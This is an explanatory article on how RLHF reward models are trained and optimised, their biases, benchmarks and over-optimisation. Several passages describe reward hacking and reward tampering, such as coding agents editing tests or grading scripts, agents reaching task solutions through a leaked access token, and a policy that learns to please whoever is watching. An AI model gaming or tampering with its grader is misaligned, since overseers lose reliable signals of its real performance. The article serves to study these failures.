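# Reward models in RLHF, and whether it is safe to optimise capable agents against them

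## How a reward model is trained and optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare pairs of the system's outputs, and developers train a separate model, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. They then adjust the original system, called the policy, so that the reward model gives its outputs higher scores. The policy assigns a probability to each possible output or action. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. It credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the present form of RLHF, which later became the main way of preparing large language models for release.

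The method is appealing because most people can tell which of two summaries is better, even though almost nobody can write down a formula for a good one. The drawback is that developers train the policy against a prediction of people's judgements. The predicted score is a proxy reward, a quantity that developers optimise in place of what people want, and it can go wrong at several points.

### From comparisons to a score

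Training starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. Developers keep a frozen copy as the reference policy and measure later changes against it. They take a prompt, sample two responses, y and y′, and ask a person which is better. They record only the prompt, the two responses and the person's choice.

The reward model turns a prompt and a response into a number, r(y). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links these numbers to choices:

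P(y preferred to y′) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, it has an 88% chance. Developers fit the scores by adjusting the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −ln P over all the pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to this sum if the chosen response is 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. In the second case, the gradient with respect to the score gap is about seven times as large.

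The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 101, so a score of 4 does not mean "good" in any absolute sense. Since the two responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, the comparisons also do not determine how answers to different prompts should score relative to each other.

The gap between two responses' scores measures how reliably people pick one over the other, not how much better it is. Casper and colleagues give an example in which evaluators always credit action A with a value of 1. They credit action B with 10 in 40% of cases and with 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook its merits. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit scores it about 0.4 points higher, although the value credited to B averages 4, compared with 1 for A. Disagreement between people causes a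 related problem. In three early RLHF projects cited in their survey, agreement among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. The usual fit treats this disagreement as noise, so the response that most annotators prefer scores higher.

A gap that matters more for safety is in how the reward model scores outputs unlike any that people compared. Many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data, and still disagree about everything else. Optimisation then leads the policy towards outputs that the reference policy seldom produced. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is now used on. Developers usually respond by collecting fresh comparisons after some policy training. If they wait too long, the policy reaches outputs whose scores are unreliable, but collecting too often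 wastes labels. Fresh comparisons also cover only what the policy still produces, so if the reward model wrongly gave a good kind of answer low scores, the policy may have stopped producing it before anyone could correct them.

### Two ways to raise the score

Raising the score step by step is called hill-climbing, and the simplest version is best-of-n. The developer samples n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. A response can be returned only if it is among the n samples, so best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

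Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters instead. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm common in current language-model training, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. Four responses that score 1, 2, 3 and 6 get values of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes the words of the last response more likely and those of the first two less likely, and training repeats this over many thousands of prompts. Because of the division, a group whose scores differ by a few hundredths pushes the policy as strongly as one whose scores differ by several points. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, small errors in the reward model can therefore determine which responses the update favours.

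Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, but repeated updates have no such limit. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. Researchers usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the updated policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each response has become. A response that is now 20 times as likely contributes ln 20, or about 3 nats, to that average. The KL divergence for best-of-16 cannot exceed ln 16, or about 2.8 nats.

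To keep the policy near the reference policy, developers can subtract a charge for this distance. The quantity they maximise is then

E[r] − λ KL

where E[r] is the policy's average score and λ is the price of each nat. *SWE-Critix* (2026), on training models to judge the work of coding agents, uses this objective and gives the penalty's purpose as stopping the policy from straying too far. The objective has an exact solution: multiply the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/λ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. With λ = 1, an extra point of score makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals. With λ = 0.1, the same point makes it about 22,000 times as likely. So a small λ restrains very little, except that a response the reference policy could never produce stays impossible.

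The KL penalty also doesn't depend on quality, so it is as large for a shift towards an unusual good answer as for a shift towards an equally unusual bad one. Early experimenters still found it necessary because, as Casper and colleagues report, language models trained without it often learned to produce nonsense. Some current developers have dropped it. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes removing the KL term from reasoning training to speed up improvement. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports using no KL penalty for any of the specialist models behind the team's largest system. In both cases the scores came mostly from sources other than a model of human preferences.

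### Preference models, judging models and tests

A grader is any procedure that scores a system's work. One kind is a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Another uses tests or rules, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer against the known one, or runs code and checks whether it behaves correctly. Training with tests or rules is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

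A language model that judges work against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, falls between the two. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes the usual scoring method, in which the judge answers yes or no on each criterion and the score is the weighted share of yeses. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a response fails only the one weighted 2, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend training to tasks with no single correct answer but make it depend heavily on the judge.

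These graders fail in different ways, so evidence about one may not apply to another. A preference model can misjudge any output unlike those it was trained on. A test is consistent but covers only what its writer thought to check. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found coding tasks whose tests checked something unrelated to the written instructions, and others whose tests required a typo as the correct output. A rubric can leave out something important, and the model applying it can misread the work.

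For chat, developers of open-weight models still rely on learned judgement, though its form is changing. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model (a language model that evaluates responses) on human preference data, then used it throughout reinforcement learning and again in a final RLHF stage. Z.ai combined rules, conventional reward models and generative ones. It considered the conventional models easier to exploit and the generative ones noisier. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek gave up conventional single-score reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and is trained to judge and answer at the same time. The judge therefore has the same parameters as the policy it evaluates, and presumably some of the same blind spots.

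Developers train agents, meaning systems that act through tools over many steps, mostly against tests where tests exist, but they also train capable agents against judges. NVIDIA scored its software agents pass or fail on each task's tests. In the later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it combined training against verifiers and reward models in one stage, using whichever suited each sample, but the specialist agent model that followed trained only on executable terminal, software and search tasks. Outside software, the K2 Team scored tool-using agents partly by automatic checks on the final state of a database and partly by a language-model judge. Its agents for office work, which produce documents and spreadsheets, got their task scores entirely from a judge that inspected the finished files.

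### What changes when the policy is an agent

A chat response is a single output with one score, but an agent produces a trajectory, a long sequence of actions and their results, which the grader often scores only once, at the end. In the K2 Team's office-work training, trajectories grew to about 36,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) over about 14 turns. With a single score, the update makes everything the agent wrote more likely or everything less likely, so a careless step in a successful trajectory is reinforced along with the useful ones.

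Developers can add smaller rewards and penalties during a task, but the agent is then optimised for these too. The K2 Team penalised malformed and repeated tool calls. The optimised score, which included these penalties, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the score for the tasks alone rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the apparent gain came from avoiding penalties.

An agent's actions also have lasting effects. A user can ignore a bad chat answer, but an agent may have deleted a file or sent a message before anyone scores its work. This also limits best-of-n, because a developer can run sixteen copies of an agent in sealed test environments and keep only the best result, but can't undo the other fifteen if each copy has emailed a client. A grader that looks only at the end result misses much of what the agent did. The Qwen Team points out that tests on the final state of a software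 project cannot show whether the agent fixed the bug itself or copied the original fix from the internet.

The situation an agent faces at step 20 depends partly on what it did in the previous 19 steps. If, for illustration, each step had a 98% chance of keeping the agent in situations like those the grader's makers had in mind, its chance of staying in them for 50 steps would be 36%. Optimisation makes the agent more likely to leave them if unfamiliar situations happen to score well. The K2 Team accidentally created such a situation when its engineers put an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub into their test environments so that agents could make more requests. The token also opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to the tasks.

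### Four faults

When a policy scores highly but behaves badly, the cause may be the rater, the reward model, the policy's own goal or the scoring process. Casper and colleagues group the known problems similarly, into problems with human feedback, the reward model, the policy, and the joint training of the reward model and policy. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF.

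Raters can be wrong. In one study that the survey cites, people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A reward model that perfectly fit their judgments would reproduce their mistakes, and more comparisons from the same people would only reinforce them. The survey classes carelessness as a tractable problem and the difficulty of judging work that is too hard for the rater as a fundamental one.

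In other cases, the raters would have judged correctly, but the reward model mispredicts their judgement. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of reward-model training raised the score for them. A person shown the output would notice this fault at once, so new human comparisons help. Milder biases, such as favouring longer responses, are harder to spot.

A policy can learn a goal other than the one the score rewarded, even if every score in training was correct. This can happen when two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training and differ only in use. For example, an assistant that learned to help users and one that learned to please whoever is watching might earn identical scores as long as someone is watching. Developers cannot distinguish the two by making the reward model more accurate on the training cases, and would need cases in which the goals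 conflict.

The remaining fault is reward tampering, which is interference with the process that produces the score. A coding agent that edits the tests, or the script that runs them, can pass without exploiting any error in the original tests. The Qwen Team therefore treats tampering separately from incomplete or badly matched tests, and monitors the agent's actions as well as its result. An agent with a command line may have access to the grader's files, whereas a chat model that returns a single block of text can do little to tamper beyond misleading the person or model that reads it.

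## What reward models learn to score highly

A reward model can score bad answers highly even when nobody has tampered with it. Any feature that helps predict which responses people chose can affect the score, whether or not it was the reason for their choice. If people often choose the longer of two answers because it is more complete, the model may reward completeness, length or both, and length is much easier to detect. Optimising against a score that rewards length then favours long answers even when the extra words add nothing.

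### How a feature enters the score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They keep the network that turns a prompt and response into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and add a linear layer that converts the embedding into a score. The embedding already carries information about a response's length, format and tone. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that the new layer can therefore inherit and amplify signals unrelated to what people wanted.

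*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, a public mixture of preference datasets used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one response used list formatting, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time.

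The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into points. A reward model that could detect only list formatting would best fit the data by scoring a list ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points, higher than plain prose. The bonus for jargon would be about 0.18 points. A real reward model detects much more than formatting, so it could reward whatever made those lists better, such as clearer organisation, and give no bonus for the list itself, but the comparisons may not force it to. In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective with λ = 0.1, a 0.64-point bonus multiplies the odds of the list version over an equally good prose version by about 600.

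### Testing one feature at a time

Long answers tend to have more lists, facts and technical terms, so ordinary comparisons can't show which feature a reward model is responding to. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result back to a plain version. They compared these two rewrites because both had passed through the same model, so quirks of its style should largely cancel out. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view was taken as the human preference.

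Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, scored the pairs. List versions outscored plain ones in 89.5% of pairs, and wordier versions outscored shorter ones in 60.1%. Across all features, the models' preference contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness the figure was above 50%, which is worse than chance.

Choosing lists at a high rate is not in itself an error, because people liked the lists too. Structure produced the lowest disagreement of the five features, at roughly 15%. The annotators behind the training data also slightly favoured jargon, but the judges in the experiment liked it less once other differences were removed. This suggests that the annotators had partly been responding to something else that tended to accompany jargon, and that the reward models had learned to score the jargon itself highly.

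On a scale from −1 to +1, the average correlation between having more of one of the five features and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. People mildly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the reward model clearly favoured them. Bharadwaj and colleagues caution that human judges may notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two answers, which could make them harsher than annotators working on ordinary data. The test also covered only single questions in English. The four reward models were trained on the same data, so part of the result may be specific to that data.

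The reward models scored the sycophantic version higher about as often as people preferred it, but their choices differed from the human majority's on about 41% of individual pairs. Three general language models used as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing a fitted reward model with a prompted judge, as some developers now do, therefore doesn't by itself remove the problem.

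### Biases that a simple edit removes, and those it does not

Questions with known answers give a firmer test, because a reward model that scores a wrong answer above a right one is clearly wrong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. One was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small text-analysis network. The other four were recent, and one led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

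One test of length bias used school mathematics problems to compare an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise answer of about 171 words and a padded one of about 477. The older model picked the padded correct answer over the incorrect one far more reliably than it picked the concise one, where it did no better than chance. Several of the newer models erred the other way, more often scoring the short incorrect answer above the padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that reward models favour length, although all five still had a significant length bias in one direction or the other.

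All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When both answers were wrong, the reward models tended to score the confident one higher. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained against such scores would be rewarded for sounding certain whether or not it was right. Accuracy also varied by between 2% and 28% depending on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options.

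The sycophancy test used only questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. It then added a suggestion from the user. The best model's scores followed incorrect suggestions in 24% of cases, and the worst model's did so in 63%. A recent Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI followed correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and incorrect ones 58% of the time. A lack of knowledge cannot explain these errors, because the model had scored the correct answer highest before the suggestion was added.

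Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias with a linear edit. For length, they averaged the embeddings of many padded answers, subtracted the average for concise answers, and treated the difference as the direction in which the network represents verbosity. They removed each embedding's component along that direction before the final layer computed the score. The edit needs few labelled examples and no retraining.

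The edit worked well for length. In the older model, it cut the correlation between a response's length and its score on a separate set of prompts from 0.61 to 0.07. Similar edits reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and significantly reduced the effect of answer order in three. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of its original 70.1%. But the edit could also remove useful information. When the team labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence, completely deleting the confidence directions made the two Llama-based models' scores less sensitive to whether the confidence was justified. A half-strength deletion preserved or improved that sensitivity.

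No such edit fixed sycophancy. Deleting the direction for agreement reduced agreement with users whether they were right or wrong, or caused other losses. This makes sense, since a response that agrees with a correct user is also correct, and agreement and correctness occur together throughout ordinary preference data.

The team classes a fifth bias, sensitivity to the style of particular language models, as similarly resistant because style is hard to separate from content. They measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others, and found that this correlated with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. At 0.4, familiarity of style would account for up to 16% of the variation in how responses ranked.

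### What the starting model contributes

The biases above come at least partly from the comparisons. A reward model also inherits tendencies from the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured some of these in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They take a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and score every token in the reward model's vocabulary as the reply. This ranks every possible single-token answer from best to worst, so they don't have to choose which answers to test.

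An earlier study by several of the same researchers used this method on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The new study tested ten leading reward models, all based on Gemma or Llama, on 54 versions of the question. Half of the versions asked for the greatest thing or something similarly positive, and half asked for the worst.

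Christian and colleagues used a list of 263 words to turn word rankings into a measure of values. Psychologists had sorted the list into agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern the pursuit of individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships with others. On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On negative questions the pattern reversed. If the models simply scored certain words highly whatever the question, the pattern would have been the same on both kinds of question.

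The difference had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. With normally distributed values, a d of 0.4 means a value drawn from the higher group would exceed one drawn from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a good deal. The difference was easier to see at the top of the rankings, where optimisation has most effect. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

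Christian and colleagues also tested words for authority, fairness, care, loyalty and sanctity, and again found differences between the two families. These results are less clear because, for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both positive and negative questions. That could reflect a general tendency to favour those words rather than a difference in values.

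The agency and communion split traces back to the original language models. It appeared in a comparison of the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 of the words as answers to the same questions. Both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions trained only to predict text showed the split, so it was present before any reward model was trained.

A second analysis ran the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective backwards. Someone who knows the policies before and after optimisation can solve it for the reward:

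r(y) = λ ln(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) + constant

Here π₁(y) and π₂(y) are the probabilities that the first and second policies give to response y. The formula gives the reward function that would turn the first policy into the second. Under mild conditions, it works for any two language models with a common set of tokens, even if neither was derived from the other. The raw formula exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would produce, so the team multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. As a check, they trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words associated with authority, and the weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

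"Freedom" was the highest-scoring token for the "greatest thing" question when Gemma was the first model and Llama the second. "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally widened with model size.

More preference data can narrow the difference without removing it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two small starting models, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. With other data, in amounts from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, larger amounts narrowed the gap further, and mitigating it appeared to take roughly 100,000. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen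 still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of public reward models, whose training deliberately preserved the starting model's ability to generate text, still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000.

These results show that when the comparisons contain little information about a question, the starting model determines the answer. They don't show that either family is wrong, because there is no human ranking of love against freedom to check them against. One-word replies are also a narrow test. Earlier searches for high-scoring replies of several tokens produced similar patterns, but the claim that the bias reaches trained policies is inferred from the reward models' top-ranked words. For developers, this means that two reward models with the same training data and similar benchmark scores can still push a policy in different directions.

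### What a benchmark score measures

Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy, which is how often the reward model scores responses already marked as better above those marked as worse. In RewardBench, the most widely used, each prompt comes with two responses, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. *RM-Bench* (2024) also uses pairs, and focuses on whether reward models detect subtle differences in content and how much style affects their scores.

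*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including three wrong responses with each right one, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts were written by real users and not previously published. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following exact instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". A sixth group contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the differences among the right ones.

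Models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. The best reward model averaged 84.1%. It reached 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on following exact instructions. Fein and colleagues tested this model and four others, and found that it favoured a user's wrong suggestion on 31% of the questions it otherwise got right.

A reward model can therefore be highly accurate and still have a bias that optimisation could exploit. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to counter the five biases, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the models' average RewardBench score hardly changed. Developers can't rely on a benchmark to detect a fault if its score stays nearly the same when the fault is reduced.

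### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results quite well. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers per question with one language model, and had each of 113 reward models select the one it scored highest. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. In *RM-Bench*, too, reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics.

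Reinforcement learning weakens the link between a reward model's benchmark score and the performance of the policy trained against it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, the RewardBench score had come to correlate negatively with policy performance. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models on a policy that began with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those that scored between about 50% and 68.5% on the benchmark all produced policies that averaged near 60. The comparison used the best checkpoint from each training run, so it leaves out any later decline under continued optimisation.

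Whether the reward model and the policy came from the same starting model mattered more. Reward models built on a different starting model often failed to improve the policy at all, even when they had top benchmark scores. Performance also dropped, though less, when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own policy, instead of downloading the finished model.

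Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. They define the reward variance for a prompt as the average squared distance of a response's score from the policy's mean score, taken over the responses that the policy is likely to produce:

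Var(r) = E[(r(y) − E[r])²]

If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write, the variance of the reward is close to zero, and so is the training gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise either the proxy or the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3), where Var(r) is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher.

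A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while a much less accurate one can train it faster. In an extreme case, a reward model gives one good response a very high score and ranks almost everything else wrongly. The policy moves quickly to the good response, so the other errors hardly matter. The proof that a less accurate model can work faster assumes that each response has its own adjustable probability, which is much simpler than a real language model. Ranking every pair correctly does guarantee success with best-of-n, because choosing the highest-scoring response requires only the order.

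The experiment tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A large public reward model served as the gold reward, standing in for human judgement. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. The sixth proxy was the gold reward with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order.

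| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
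| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate but raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in the gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations illustrate the theory, but they are poor estimates of what a developer would find elsewhere, because they come from only a few reward models, one of which was constructed to make the point. The main experiments also used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the spread of scores. That division should offset some of the slowdown from uniformly small gaps between scores.

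The accuracy columns show a separate weakness in benchmarks. Of the five proxies, the one most accurate on the dataset's responses was the least accurate on the policy's own. A benchmark built from other models' responses would have ranked it first. Proxies of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

High variance doesn't make a reward model safe either. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise to match. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy being trained. Policies trained with accurate reward models generally reached a given level of true quality while staying closer to the reference policy. Variance mostly determines how fast training proceeds, while accuracy on the policy's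 own responses helps determine whether training improves true quality.

### Accuracy on agents' work

Most reward models were trained on chat answers, and the actions of agents are still further from that training data. Even a single action can be hard to judge. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 requests, each with one correct and one incorrect tool call (a structured command to an outside program). The errors were often small, such as setting the number of players in a game to five when the user wanted six. Of eight reward models that score highly on RewardBench, most did poorly on these calls, while six large language models acting as judges all scored above 80%.

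Being good at judging chat evidently did not make reward models good at checking a tool call's parameters. The cause seems to be their training data more than scoring with a single number. When Agarwal and colleagues trained conventional reward models on 180,000 examples of correct and incorrect calls, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, beat all the reward models and judges they compared it with. A separate paper also called *ToolRM* (2025) likewise found significant gaps in both specialised reward models and leading language models on its own benchmark of tool use.

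Full trajectories are harder to judge. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built pairs of trajectories in which agents used tools over 2 to 64 turns, averaging about 11. In some pairs, the worse agent claimed to have used a tool when it had not, or kept repeating a failed command. In others, it continued with an old plan after the user had changed the requirements. To stop judges relying on appearance, the researchers included bad trajectories that matched the good ones in length and style. They made some of these by taking a successful trajectory and changing what the agent told the user but not the record of its tool calls.

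Conventional reward models, generative reward models and general language models acting as judges all had substantial difficulty picking the better of two trajectories, and their accuracy fell sharply on long ones. Length alone may explain some of the decline, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which many reward models also did worse on long documents. A panel of three language models chose the labels treated as correct, and another judge checked them. In a sample of 291 pairs, two people usually agreed on which trajectory was better. Their agreement suggests that the task has a clear answer, but it is weaker evidence that the panel found that answer.

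Reward models chosen for their high chat scores did poorly on tool calls, and accuracy fell as trajectories grew longer. Both results suggest that a good chat score overstates how well a reward model will judge an agent. Subtracting one of these benchmarks' scores from another would give a misleading estimate of how much accuracy drops from chat to agent tasks, because guessing gives 25% on most of RewardBench 2 but 50% on a choice between two tool calls or trajectories, and the errors are subtler in some benchmarks than in others.

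Agents that operate a computer through its screen are also hard to score because their actions can have effects that never appear on screen. *CUARewardBench* (2025) follows the usual practice of giving the reward model one screenshot for each state, along with the agent's reasoning and actions. The reward model has to infer any hidden effect from the action alone.

Rule-based checks also make mistakes on these tasks. *SeekJudge* (2026) compared them with a judge based on OpenAI's Codex on about 1,000 computer-use trajectories. The two disagreed on 71, and people who re-examined those cases without knowing which verdict came from which method agreed with the judge more often than with the rules. The comparison misses errors that the judge and the rules shared, because people re-examined only the disagreements. *SeekJudge* also reports that agents trained against its own learned judge did as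 well as or better on tests than agents trained with rule-based rewards. So a learned judge can be good enough to train useful agents, at least on tasks like these, even though reward models in general become less reliable as trajectories get longer.

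## How true quality changes as optimisation increases

A reward model with these faults can still improve a policy for a while. A bias towards length, for instance, may make the policy's answers more thorough before it makes them padded. Over-optimisation begins when true quality falls as the proxy reward rises. In ordinary overfitting, a system does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert explains that an over-optimised policy instead earns higher scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect what people want.

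To find the turning point, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly during optimisation, and human judgements are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a second reward model in place of human judges. Most later work on the subject uses the paper's method or formulas.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of response quality. OpenAI had built this "gold" model for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following system. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion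 parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

They shifted all the scores so that the reference policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means an improvement of one standard deviation over the reference policy. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. A developer who sees only the proxy reward can't tell that the gold reward has started to fall.

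The smooth pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it ranked highest an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) and a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, it ranked a description of a pothole highest. The gold reward model gave that answer 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so the model that the experiment treats as the truth also makes mistakes. The gold model and the proxies share the GPT-3 architecture and may share errors, which the experiment would not detect.

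### The two curves

Gao and colleagues express the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-n, they can calculate the KL exactly. A response that outscores a fraction u of the reference policy's responses becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be the one returned. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the returned responses gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

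The gold reward R then follows a different formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α determines the initial gain and β determines how fast errors reduce it. The coefficients depend on the method, the reward model and its training data. The team found the formulas by fitting curves of various shapes to their results, not by deriving them from a theory.

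With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward on the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it equals α²/(4β) = 1.25.

| Samples (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen samples give 79% of the largest possible gain. Increasing the number of samples about 43-fold, from 1,400 to 60,000, loses 7% of that gain. The fall is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. With these coefficients, a developer would need about 200 billion samples to lose the whole gain.

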